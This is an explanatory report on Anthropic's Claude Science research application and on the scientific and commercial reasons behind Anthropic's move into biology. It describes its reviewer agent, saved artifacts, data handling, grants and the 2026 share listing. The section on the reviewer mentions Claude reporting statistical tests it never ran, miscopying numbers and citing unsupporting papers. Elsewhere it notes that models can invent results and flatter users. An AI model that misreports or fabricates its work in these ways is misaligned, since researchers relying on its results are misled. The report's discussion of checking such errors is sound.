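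"Number-one barrier" may also overstate the result. Aigazine reports that 27% of the scientists named technical limits. Added to the 79% who named reliability, that exceeds 100%, so some scientists must have given both answers, and the 79% probably mentioned reliability without necessarily ranking it first. The scientists were also talking about the models of 2025, which they mostly used for reading papers and writing code. Still, the concern was clearly common and is a reasonable one to design a product around.

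The reviewer agent is the most direct response to it. After Claude answers, and at intervals during long jobs, this second agent rereads the answer, the approved plan, the saved files and the log of commands that ran. It then looks for places where they disagree. In the lung study, it could catch errors such as these:

- Claude writes that the gene is 2.3 times as active in one cell type, but the saved table has 1.3.
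- Claude reports the result of a statistical test that it never ran.
- A reference has a DOI, the permanent identifier of an article, that leads to a different article.
- A real paper doesn't support the statement Claude cites it for.
- Claude skipped a step in the approved plan.

The biologist sees each finding with the evidence for it. Claude then has to correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply. Claude can therefore reject criticism of its own work, but the biologist can read the reviewer's full reasoning and decide who is right.

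According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, the agent doesn't repeat the analysis or judge whether the method was right for the question. If the hospital froze all the samples from diseased lungs but sent the healthy ones fresh, a difference between the two groups might come from the freezing, which damages some cells more than others. Every number would match its file and every citation could be correct, so the agent might find nothing wrong. It could also miss a programming mistake if Claude accurately reported the wrong number that the code produced.

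Another weakness is that both agents run on Claude models and can share the same mistaken beliefs. If those models have learned to identify a rare cell type by the wrong gene, the reviewer has no reason to object when Claude uses it. Review helps less with these errors than with slips such as a miscopied number.

Laboratories can add their own checks, but only for problems someone has already thought of. The biologist could instruct the reviewer to compare how the samples in each group were stored, and it would do so in every review, alongside the built-in checks.

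It is hard to know how well the reviewer works because Anthropic's description gives no figures for how many errors it finds or how often it raises false alarms. Until 22 September, it flagged working links to figures as broken. Mackenzie's *Early verdicts on Claude Science* reports that early testers thought the application's reasoning needed work, and the reviewer's checks are weakest on reasoning. The blogger shaulymd wrote in *A Browser Tab Research Lab* that a tool that checks its own citations can lull users into not checking the citations themselves.

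Automatic review is on by default for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. On Pro, a cheaper plan for individuals, it arrived only on 7 July and is off until the user turns it on. Each review uses part of the subscriber's allowance. Anthropic advertises that the reviewer works to flag unsupported claims "before results surface", but according to the documentation it runs after Claude has responded. A biologist could therefore copy a number before the reviewer has checked it.

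### The saved figure

The lung study ends with a chart of the gene's activity in each cell type. Claude saves it as what Anthropic calls an artifact, a file with its history attached. Anthropic lists five records that come with every version:

- the conversation around the time Claude saved it
- a script for making it again
- a log of every command that ran
- the software environment, with the version number of each package
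- the reviewer's findings.

If a colleague asks months later why the chart leaves out some cells, the biologist can look up the cut-off and the discussion that led to it. The biologist can also ask in plain words for a change to the chart, such as a logarithmic scale. Claude then edits the code behind the chart, and the application keeps the old version.

The script and the log sometimes disagree, in which case Anthropic advises users to trust the log. Since an update on 14 October, the application has listed more of the input files when an analysis reads many of them, so earlier charts may have incomplete lists. That could matter in a study with separate files for 20 patients.

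All of this makes it much easier to repeat the calculation. A colleague who repeated it would get the same chart, including any effect of the freezer. They would need new samples to find out whether the biology is right.

### Forks and saved pipelines

Researchers often have to choose between two reasonable methods. In Claude Science, the biologist can fork the session at any point to start a second line of work while leaving the first intact. The biologist could filter out cells using a strict cutoff in one fork and a loose cutoff in the other. If the gene is more active in the same cell types both times, the result depends less on the arbitrary choice of cutoff.

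Forking also makes it easier for a laboratory to try ten versions and publish only the most striking one. The records would help a careful reader notice this only if the laboratory also shared the other nine versions.

Once the biologist is happy with the method, they can ask Claude to turn the session's workflow into a skill. Claude loads the skill when similar work comes up, so it analyses the next set of lung samples the same way. Laboratories can also write a skill themselves, upload one or import one from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Imported skills don't update automatically, so if the original developers fix a mistake, the laboratory keeps repeating it until someone checks for a new version.

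### What NVIDIA's BioNeMo adds

Claude is a general model, and other models are much better at specialised predictions about DNA and proteins. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, offers a collection of them called BioNeMo, along with a toolkit of skills for running them. Claude Science can use the toolkit, and Anthropic highlighted three of the models at the launch:

- Evo 2 learned from the DNA of many species; it can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful and generate new DNA sequences.
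- Boltz-2 predicts the structure of a protein with another molecule attached, and how tightly a small drug-like molecule would bind.
- OpenFold3 predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, alone or together with DNA, RNA or small molecules.

In the lung study, the biologist might have 200 compounds that could attach to TGF-beta 1. Claude could prepare the input, run Boltz-2 on each compound and collect the results. Boltz-2's ranking of the compounds by predicted binding would help the laboratory choose ten to buy and test.

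Anthropic wrote that the application connects to BioNeMo "natively", but users must first import the toolkit's skills, enter an NVIDIA access key and choose where the model will run. The model can run on NVIDIA's servers or on the laboratory's own computer, if that has a suitable NVIDIA processor. Claude Science also has built-in skills for all three models, so BioNeMo mainly adds a ready-made way to run them.

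### What stays in the laboratory and what leaves it

The data files, saved charts and conversation history stay on the laboratory's computer, but whatever Claude reads goes to Anthropic, because the models run there. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* explains that each request contains the conversation so far, including the contents of files Claude has opened, the output of its code and any images it has looked at.

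For the lung study, the full table of cells could stay where it was while the code processed it. Anthropic would receive the summary tables, the charts Claude inspected, any rows the code printed, and any spreadsheet of patients' names that Claude opened.

Anthropic keeps logs of these requests. For certain models it keeps them for 30 days to support its safety work, and it may keep material longer if its safety systems flag it. Customers can't arrange for it to keep no data. On the Team and Enterprise plans, the contract bars Anthropic from training models on customers' material without their permission. On Pro and Max, whether it can train on a user's material depends on their privacy settings.

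Anthropic tells users to keep protected health information out of Claude Science. American privacy law generally requires a special contract before an outside company handles patient records for a hospital, and Anthropic's version of that contract doesn't cover Claude Science. The biologist in this example would have to remove anything that identified the patients before using their records there. Hospitals could use Claude for Healthcare, launched in January 2026, for records that contain such information.

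Data can also go to other companies. Jobs run on Modal go directly to Modal. The built-in skills for Boltz-2 and AlphaFold2, another model that predicts protein structures, compare a protein with related ones. By default, they do this by sending its sequence to a public server called ColabFold, though users can avoid this by supplying the comparison themselves. Sending the sequence makes no difference for a well-known protein like TGF-beta 1, but a drug company could disclose an unpublished design without noticing.

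The sandbox only partly protects projects on the same computer from one another. Code in one project can read the saved results of all the others, which matters to a laboratory that works for two competing companies. Until 16 September, all code that Claude ran could also access any passwords and access keys the user had saved. Now code receives a password or key only if it requests it and the user approves. Anthropic advises against relying on the sandbox alone to protect sensitive files.

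### What was new

Much of the application already existed in some form. Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude Science* lists the six connectors from October 2025 and those from January, and describes the Benchling connector in the same words as the older guide. Claude could already run code on biological data, and Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* had suggested using Claude Code to process and analyse genomic data.

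| Part | Already available | New in Claude Science |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Connectors to Benchling, PubMed, ChEMBL and others | A larger built-in set for public databases, on by default |
| Methods | Agent Skills, including the single-cell filter | Skills for running specialised biology models |
| Computing | Claude Code for writing and running programs | One workspace that manages packages, clusters and rented processors |
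| Checking | Links from answers to their sources | A reviewer agent and a full history for each saved file |
| Claude models | Opus 4.8 and others | None |

A biologist who programs well could have built much of this with Claude Code. The application probably helps most in laboratories where nobody has the time or skill to do that. Those laboratories may also find it hardest to spot a poor choice of method, which the reviewer isn't designed to catch.

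### Plans and changes since the launch

At launch, Claude Science ran on macOS and Linux. The Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans included it at no extra charge, but the free plan did not. On the Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to switch it on. Anthropic also offered academic laboratories discounted seats and credits. Anthropic says the application isn't for diagnosis or patient care.

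Work in Claude Science counts towards the same usage limits as the rest of a subscriber's plan, including Claude Code. One limit applies to each five-hour period and another to each week. If a long analysis reaches either limit, the session pauses and usually continues when the limit resets. In the first week, sessions used up subscribers' allowances even while idle, until Anthropic fixed the fault on 8 July.

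Anthropic has updated the application often. Besides the changes already described, Anthropic made these:

- 21 July: Notes that Claude had saved about one project stopped appearing in others.
- 27 August: Sessions using the newer Opus 5 model produced fewer analyses and charts that nobody had asked for.
- Mid-September: A Windows version was in use, and Anthropic was fixing problems with its installation.
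- 2 October: When safety filters flag a biology message, the application can now retry it on another Claude model.
- 20 October: Exported sessions began to include a list of what the user had approved and when.
- 5 November: On macOS and Linux, the sandbox began protecting more of the programs and startup files in a user's home folder.

Claude Science concentrated on biology and medicine at launch, but by October the overview also listed physics, mathematics, engineering and the social sciences among its intended fields. Researchers in those fields get the same code, computing and review tools, though most of the built-in databases are still for life scientists. Anthropic still described Claude Science as a beta that month.

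## Anthropic's own reasons for the move into laboratories

Dario Amodei made the case for AI in biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a year before Anthropic launched its first product for biologists. Amodei, who had done research in biology and neuroscience, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Jonah Cool, the head of partnerships, told Goldman that the essay had inspired him.

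Amodei's five to ten years start only once "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a model might arrive as early as 2026, or much later. The prediction is hard to test for now, because a defender can always answer that powerful AI doesn't exist yet.

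### Where a tenfold speed-up would come from

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. If the rate rose to ten a year, 50 to 100 such discoveries would take five to ten years instead of 50 to 100.

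He gives four grounds for thinking that more intelligence would raise the rate:

- The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck.
- Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts.
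- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI models could work on many at once.

Lockwood, who annotated the essay, found the point about repeat discoverers "powerfully compelling". But scientists with one success behind them attract better students and equipment, which could also explain their later discoveries. The CRISPR example is also less clear, because for much of those 25 years nobody knew what the system did in bacteria, and finding out took experiments. Amodei adds that some ideas, including mRNA vaccines, were delayed for years because other scientists didn't support them. A cleverer researcher might have had the same trouble.

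The calculation also depends on how fast the rest of biology advances. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and ordinary research for the other half, speeding up only the discoveries tenfold would make overall progress 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years' worth of progress, not 100. Amodei expects more because he thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the discoveries.

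### The limits Amodei concedes

Amodei thinks other factors will limit how much extra intelligence can speed up biology. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, biological data are often too poor to show what caused what, and living systems are hard to predict. Later on, the law requires clinical trials. For these reasons, and because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, he doubts that any AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

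He is more hopeful about trials than most people in the drug industry. He thinks trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug is possible when a treatment works very well, compared with roughly ten years in Sertkaya and Berger's figures. But the vaccines also had emergency funding, and Covid was spreading so fast that trials could produce results quickly.

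Amodei wrote that his list of likely achievements, which includes eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan, did not rest on "any rigorous methodology". He was still cautious when Claude Science launched in June 2026. *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* (Buntz, 2026) quotes him agreeing that biology is a "super messy evolved system", which is where sceptics start when they argue that experiments will determine how fast research moves. He also said "We don't know for sure" about whether AI would become a general scientific collaborator.

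Amodei had in mind a "virtual biologist" that would invent methods, design experiments and get them done, either by controlling robots or by directing people as a professor directs graduate students. He insisted most strongly that he was not describing a tool for analysing data. A company that believed AI could do this work would sooner or later need access to laboratories.

### Faster science as part of the mission

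In October 2025 Anthropic called faster scientific progress "a core part" of its public benefit mission. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the legal definition of that mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company has to balance this against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people it affects.

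The definition doesn't mention science or medicine. Neither did the 2021 version, quoted in Willison (2026), which referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Curing diseases would clearly fit the purpose, but Anthropic could also fulfil it without laboratory work, so the move into biology was its leaders' choice.

Anthropic's founders explained that choice to investors in a letter at the front of the S-1. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) reports that the founders believe AI could cure cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease. They also admit that encouraging AI's wider benefits partly conflicts with the usual incentives of a for-profit company. Turner recommends taking the ambitions seriously even if some of the claims deserve scepticism. The letter was also part of a document for selling shares, and large ambitions help attract investors.

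Anthropic has said that the compression is already beginning. *Introducing our Science Blog* (March 2026) gives three examples: mathematicians finding new proofs, single researchers running analyses that once needed a team, and biologists finding relationships between genes in data from millions of cells. All three are computer work, and none involves a faster experiment or a new treatment, so they are weak evidence for the medical part of Amodei's prediction. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the models at the time could invent results, agree too readily with the user and get stuck on problems that a specialist would find trivial.

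### The work between discoveries

Cool's argument for using agents is more modest than Amodei's. He compared agents with AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that solved the half-century-old problem of predicting a protein's shape. "What AlphaFold achieved is incredible," he told Goldman, but he said Anthropic was doing something different by putting AI into the daily work of research teams.

Much of that work is analysis, annotation (labelling what the data contain) and coordination between people. Cool called science "highly repetitive and often very tedious". Grace Huynh of the Allen Institute said laboratories now produce so much data that no researcher can keep it all in mind or see every connection. If agents took over more of this work, scientists would get to the next experiment sooner.

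This is easier to believe than the compressed century, because it doesn't require a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. The speedup would also be much smaller. If a year-long project includes four months of analysis and an agent cuts those to a day, the project still takes about eight months, which is 1.5 times as fast. To get near ten times, Anthropic would need agents that also chose better experiments or found new methods.

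Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales effort in healthcare and life sciences, put more weight on analysis. According to Buntz, he described the scientific method as a loop of experiment, analysis and new question, and said that it stalls at the keyboard, during analysis. That is more likely to be true in a laboratory with a backlog of sequencing data than in one that is waiting for mice to age.

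### Discoveries by the models themselves

Anthropic's long-term aim is closer to what the essay describes. In the October 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it was building tools for researchers to make discoveries and "eventually, to allow AI models to make these discoveries autonomously". Connectors and skills make sense as preparation for this, because an agent doing research alone needs to use the databases and programs scientists use.

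The company's language moved quickly in that direction. In January 2026, Kauderer-Abrams said that customers should not let Claude write clinical trials and deal with the FDA on its own. By the end of June, Jandali was saying, "Claude can run the work, not help with it". These statements are compatible if Claude runs the analysis and people still make the decisions, but the emphasis had clearly changed. In October, the founders wrote in the S-1 that Anthropic had "started to directly make biological discoveries with Claude".

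Anthropic's best example of Claude's autonomy comes from mathematics. The company reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer could check every step of that proof, whereas a biological hypothesis needs a physical test. Anthropic says Claude "helped at each step" of its own laboratory's work on vaults, which are large particles found inside cells.

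This aim also gives the company a reason to work closely with scientists. Anthropic says it builds training environments and tests to make Claude better at research, and that partnerships with universities and companies provide feedback from real use. It makes a similar argument for developing drugs.

### What Anthropic gives away

Anthropic made four offers of grants and free subscriptions in the summer of 2026, which are some evidence that it means what it says about its mission.

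| Month | Offer | Maximum per recipient | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Science projects | $30,000 in credits | Up to 50 projects, at first mainly in biology and medicine |
| July | Rare disease grants | $50,000 in credits over six months | Researchers and young biotech companies |
| August | Free or discounted subscriptions | 25 seats for a year | Laboratories at universities and nonprofit institutes |
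| August | Wider AI for Science credits | $50,000 in credits per project | Researchers in any science |

The June offer would total $1.5 million if Anthropic filled all 50 places and gave each project the full amount. That is less than half a percent of what Anthropic paid for Coefficient Bio, and the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. Modal, which rents out processors, promised some projects up to $2,000 more. The projects were to run from 1 September to 1 December.

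Anthropic did not state the number of rare disease grants or their total value. About 400 million people have one of more than 7,000 rare diseases, but each disease affects so few people that companies have little reason to study it. One track of the scheme funds basic research, such as looking for mechanisms that several diseases share. Its results will go on the public website of the Monarch Initiative, a consortium that reconciles disease definitions from dozens of sources.

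The other track is for people developing treatments. Anthropic says getting from a confirmed genetic diagnosis to a treatment the patient can receive takes one to two years. Developers spend much of that time waiting for a manufacturing slot, running safety studies one after another and compiling thousands of pages of documents. Claude can help most with the documents. It could also look for mechanisms that several gene therapies share, which might let developers test those therapies in one trial instead of applying to regulators separately for each patient.

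Anthropic linked these grants to its wish to bring AI to areas "that might not emerge naturally through market forces". It also conceded that Claude can't help where data are too sparse or badly organised, and may do little about insurance or access to diagnosis.

The August subscriptions are worth more. A standard seat is free instead of $20 a month, and a premium seat, with five times the usage, is $15 instead of $100, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*. At list prices, the year's discount on all 10,000 seats would be $2.4 million if they were all standard and $10.2 million if they were all premium. Anthropic said it intended to go well beyond the first 10,000.

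Anthropic also opened its credits to other sciences, after mostly supporting biologists until then. By late October it had backed hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics, chemistry, climate science and mathematics. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partner organisations. The wider range of fields fits a mission to speed up science in general better than a plan to sell software to drug companies. But for safety reasons, biologists and chemists could use only Opus-class models at first.

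### Generosity or customer recruitment

A scientist who learns to work with Claude for free may later pay for it, or ask a future employer to pay. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* calls the application "a commercial move" by a company racing to win paying customers before it listed its shares. Kauderer-Abrams wanted biologists to rely on Claude as programmers did. According to 24/7 Space News, he told CNBC in 2025 that the field was "a big investment area".

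Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and he expected Anthropic to go on talking mostly about risks. Less than two years later, Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) advertised the June launch event with the prospect of "the greatest era of scientific discovery in human history". The intended audience included academics and senior drug company executives.

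The timing counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the essay and the first grants came well before the share listing. The terms of the gifts are more informative than their size, which is weak evidence because a few million dollars is a small sum for a company this large, whichever motive it had.

Some of Anthropic's reasons look like those behind an ordinary free trial. *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the legal terms of the offer, requires a laboratory to supply a payment method even for free seats. After 12 months the plan renews automatically at the price then in effect unless the laboratory cancels, though Anthropic promises to send an email first. A help article with the same title restricts the offer to groups whose institutions don't already have a Claude Enterprise agreement. This directs the seats to people without access, but it also protects existing sales.

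Recipients can spend the credits only on Claude, which is a more basic limitation. Amodei named poor data and slow experiments as the main obstacles in biology, so a donor interested only in faster cures would probably pay for some laboratory work too.

Gifts that are useful without Claude are better evidence of a public purpose. In September Anthropic released code that made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times as fast on average, and laboratories can use it without being customers. The protein design competition it announced at the same time, with the company Adaptyv Bio, offers up to $1 million in Claude credits, but also laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. The public results from the rare disease grants will also help other researchers, whichever AI model they use.

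Anthropic probably has both motives, and its legal form allows both. They will be easier to tell apart when helping scientists starts to reduce its sales. The earliest free subscriptions expire at the end of August 2027, and Anthropic will then have to decide how much to charge laboratories that have come to depend on Claude.

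## The commercial reasons: growth beyond coding before a share listing

Anthropic launched Claude Science 29 days after taking the first formal step towards selling its shares to the public. The commercial explanation of its science push starts from that timing. Anthropic had grown very fast by selling to programmers, and it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. It needed new kinds of customers, and it needed investors to believe they would come.

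| Date in 2026 | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | |
| 1 June | Submits a confidential draft of its S-1 | |
| 30 June | | Releases Claude Science and announces its own drug programmes |
| 26 October | Publishes the S-1 | |
| 27 October | | Describes its drug development work with six partners |
| 2 November | Adds third-quarter results to the S-1 | |
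| 19 November | Shares begin trading after a sale at $83 each | |

The May funding round valued Anthropic at about two and a half times its February valuation. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says Anthropic deliberately timed its June filing to reach public investors before OpenAI, which was valued at $852 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced only that the draft filing gave it "the option to go public" once the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had finished its review.

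The November sale covered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion at $83 each. The Associated Press reported that the price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

American law restricts how a company can promote its shares while it prepares to sell them, but the company can still announce products as usual. The Claude Science launch was therefore one way to show investors a new market that summer.

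### How much depends on coding

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes software engineers and start-ups as the company's ideal market, especially since Claude Code became popular at the end of 2025.

Most customers pay for the amount of text that Claude reads and writes. A coding agent processes a lot of text because it reads many files, writes a program, runs it and tries again when it fails. According to Hobart, among business customers, a heavy user of Claude Code (at the 95th percentile) spends about 20 times as much a month as someone who doesn't use it. Some of the programs these people write also send requests to Claude, so they continue to produce revenue after the coding is finished.

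That comparison doesn't give coding's share of the total. Neither do the figures that reporters and analysts took from the S-1, which divide revenue by customer size, payment method, sales channel and model age, but not by industry. Those figures also don't show how much revenue comes from drug companies.

Growth appeared to be slowing by the autumn. Hobart reports that revenue rose by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second, when it reached $11.6 billion, but by only about 45% in the third. Even at that quarterly rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) lists "Growth Slows as the Coding Era Ends" as one of five overlooked points in the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead attributes the slowdown to users disliking several of Anthropic's recent models while OpenAI's improved, and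 therefore expected growth to pick up again. If that explanation is right, the slowdown was a problem of product quality, which selling to biologists wouldn't fix.

Anthropic's revenue is also less secure than its size suggests. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. More than 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, so Anthropic has to keep winning over the same customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Customers in another industry would spread the risk, since a drug company's research budget doesn't fall just because software companies are spending less.

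### Computing commitments

By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which would be $68 billion over a year at the same rate. That is slightly less than the $70 billion due, even before staff costs.

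Anthropic is tied to most of its suppliers, although many of its customers can leave at any time. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put the total of seven contracts in the October version of the S-1 at $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

These commitments are the best argument that Anthropic needed to find new markets, but they don't show that it needed money from drug companies in 2026. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Its operating loss for the first half was $693 million.

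Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss in that quarter. It could still afford to wait several years for a new industry to become profitable. That suits drug development, where a customer may not know for a decade whether a product works.

### Why drug companies are attractive customers

Large drug companies spend $150 to $200 billion a year on research and development, according to The Decoder. If they spent 2% of that on Claude, Anthropic would earn $3 to $4 billion a year, only 4 to 6% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

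The technology analyst Ben Bajarin, whom Fried quotes, put spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year, at least seven times what drug companies spend on all their research. Life sciences could be a good business for Anthropic, but they couldn't pay for its computing on their own. The commercial case is stronger if the drug industry is one of several it hopes to sell to.

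Drug companies might pay more than other customers because failure costs them so much. The Decoder reports that Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive on Anthropic's board, sees room to double the share of drug candidates that reach approval, from 8% to 16%. A company would then need about six candidates for each approved drug instead of twelve. If Claude achieved even a small part of that improvement, customers would hardly care about its price. But Narasimhan was describing what might be possible, and he considers choosing the right target the biggest difficulty.

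Help with paperwork is easier to sell to drug companies than help with discovery, because a buyer can judge a document in a day, while a claim that Claude chooses better drug targets could take years to check. Drug companies have to document their experiments, write trial protocols and assemble applications to regulators, and Claude can help with all of this. In the October 2025 demonstration that SiliconANGLE described, the scientist used Claude to generate a study report for regulators.

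The prospect of long contracts may also attract Anthropic. A drug company that has tested a system, trained its staff on it and used it to prepare documents for regulators has good reason to keep it for the rest of a drug programme, which can last ten years. This would help Anthropic because many of its current customers make no multi-year commitments. It is unclear how many drug companies have made them.

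By January 2026 Anthropic was working with AstraZeneca, Sanofi and Genmab, according to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026). The commercial effort therefore began well before the June filing.

### Repeating the success in coding

Anthropic's managers compared biology with coding from the start. In October 2025 Eric Kauderer-Abrams told CNBC that he wanted a "meaningful percentage" of life science work to run on Claude "in the same way that that happens today with coding". According to Newsio, which carried the interview, he also called this "the threshold moment" when Anthropic had decided to invest heavily. At the Claude Science launch, MedCity News reported, life sciences sales lead Zubair Jandali drew a parallel with software development.

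Claude Science has agents that search databases, write code, run it and review the result, so a biologist who works in it all day could use Claude about as much as a programmer does. A scientist who only asks Claude to summarize papers uses it far less. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to offer a workbench that moves scientists from asking questions to running long analyses.

Programmers can test Claude's code within seconds and then give it another task, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for experimental results before deciding what to analyse next. Companies with large stores of existing data would have more work for Claude in the meantime than a small laboratory.

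Science could also improve Anthropic's reputation. Lloyd Price, a partner at Nelson Advisors, which advises on mergers in digital health, said that moving into life sciences would bring AI companies new revenue and change how the public feels about them, calling it "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). Many people associate AI with risks and demand for resources, and a new medicine would be easier to defend than a faster way to write software. Price was giving an outside adviser's opinion of the whole industry, including OpenAI, which was also preparing to list its shares.

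### What Anthropic told investors about science

Medicine comes first among the benefits of AI that the founders describe at the front of the S-1. The main statements about biology and drug companies in the document are:

- **Cures:** The founders believe AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". As Turner quotes them, their hopes for cures extend to rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases.
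- **Discoveries:** They mention a "molecular machine" discovered with Claude that might become a tool for biotechnology, perhaps for editing genes.
- **Misuse:** They warn that people could use AI to design biological weapons, and say that Anthropic has guardrails and special access programmes to prevent this.
- **Customers:** Anthropic works with nine of the ten largest drug companies, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026).

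The last statement is the most useful for estimating sales, but it could mean anything from a drug company using Claude throughout its research to a few of its programmers using Claude Code. According to Fried, half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, so most large drug companies are probably customers. Investors can learn from the number that Anthropic has contacts in nearly all of them, but not how much research runs on Claude.

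Mowshowitz points to a passage in the S-1's roughly 94 pages of risk factors about Fable's storage of customers' data, and lists data retention among the reasons for a weak third quarter. Retention could be a particular obstacle in the drug industry, where an unpublished compound may be a company's most valuable secret. Claude Science also has no zero-data-retention option.

After the listing, CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* presented curing disease as Anthropic's plan for showing investors that it could sustain growth and make a profit. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, concluded instead that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

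Mowshowitz's reading fits the finances better. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing makes sense for a company that wants the strongest general model and plans to sell it to every industry. Even very good sales to drug companies would cover only a small part of the cost. Curing disease is a much more appealing goal to present to the public, which may be why the company puts it first. The cover of Anthropic's filing lists its industry code as 7372, which covers packaged software.

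### The cost of entering biology

Anthropic paid just over $400 million in shares for Coefficient Bio, its largest known life sciences purchase. At the third-quarter rate, it takes in that much in a little over two days. According to Tully, it spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, about 14 times the price of Coefficient.

Such low spending is weak evidence that Anthropic was relying on biology for its growth. A company that expected much of its future income to come from drug development would probably have bought more than two tiny biotech companies by November 2026. But most of Anthropic's investment was not in these purchases. Scientists use the same Claude models as programmers, so Anthropic had already paid for the most expensive part of the product. The connectors, application, specialists and sales team it still needed cost comparatively little.

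The possible gain from the share sale was much larger. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, a 1% rise is worth $17.5 billion, more than 40 times the price of Coefficient. If the prospect of curing diseases made investors even slightly more confident, the push into science could have paid for itself before a drug company signed a contract. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to talk about biology, whatever it earned there, but nobody can measure how much of the share price came from hopes for medicine. Most professional commentary on the S-1 concentrated on revenue growth, computing and control of the company.

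### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic also risked leaving the market to its rivals. In January 2026 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for hospitals and ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask about them. A few days later Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare, which did similar work with more emphasis on insurers' paperwork.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, released in April, is a model made for the life sciences. Anthropic instead gives scientists its general models and builds the scientific parts around them. When a new Claude model comes out, biologists benefit from improvements that Anthropic made for all its customers. The disadvantage is that Claude has to use other models, such as Boltz-2, for specialised predictions.

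Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been working on drugs for much longer than Anthropic. In 2021 it set up Isomorphic Labs under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to design drugs with AI models that build on AlphaFold. Isomorphic works on its own drugs and on targets chosen by partners, including Eli Lilly and Novartis. The partners pay an upfront fee and more if the work reaches agreed stages, so Isomorphic earns most when its molecules succeed. Anthropic charges for Claude whether or not the research succeeds, so its income is steadier, but it gets no share in a successful drug unless it develops one itself.

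Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is closer to Claude Science. Several agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's ideas and rank them, and scientists then test the most promising ones in the laboratory. It mainly helps scientists decide what to study, while Claude Science does more of the data analysis that follows, although Anthropic also wants Claude to help choose experiments.

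Google competes with Anthropic, but like Amazon and Microsoft, it also invests in the company, supplies it with computing power and sells Claude through its cloud marketplace. The three marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, Fried reports, and their owners collect a fee. If a drug company chose Claude over Google's own tools but bought it through Google's cloud, Google would still make money from the sale.

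### The timing as evidence of motive

Competition is another possible commercial reason for the June launch, separate from impressing investors. GPT-Rosalind had come out about ten weeks earlier, and Anthropic would have had reason to respond to it even without a share sale.

The 27 October announcement came one day after Anthropic published the S-1, which makes its timing look more suspicious. But Anthropic also published scientific results in August and September, so almost any S-1 date would have fallen within a few weeks of a scientific announcement. The SEC's review also affected when Anthropic could file. Anthropic may have timed the two deliberately, but the closeness of the dates alone is weak evidence that it did.

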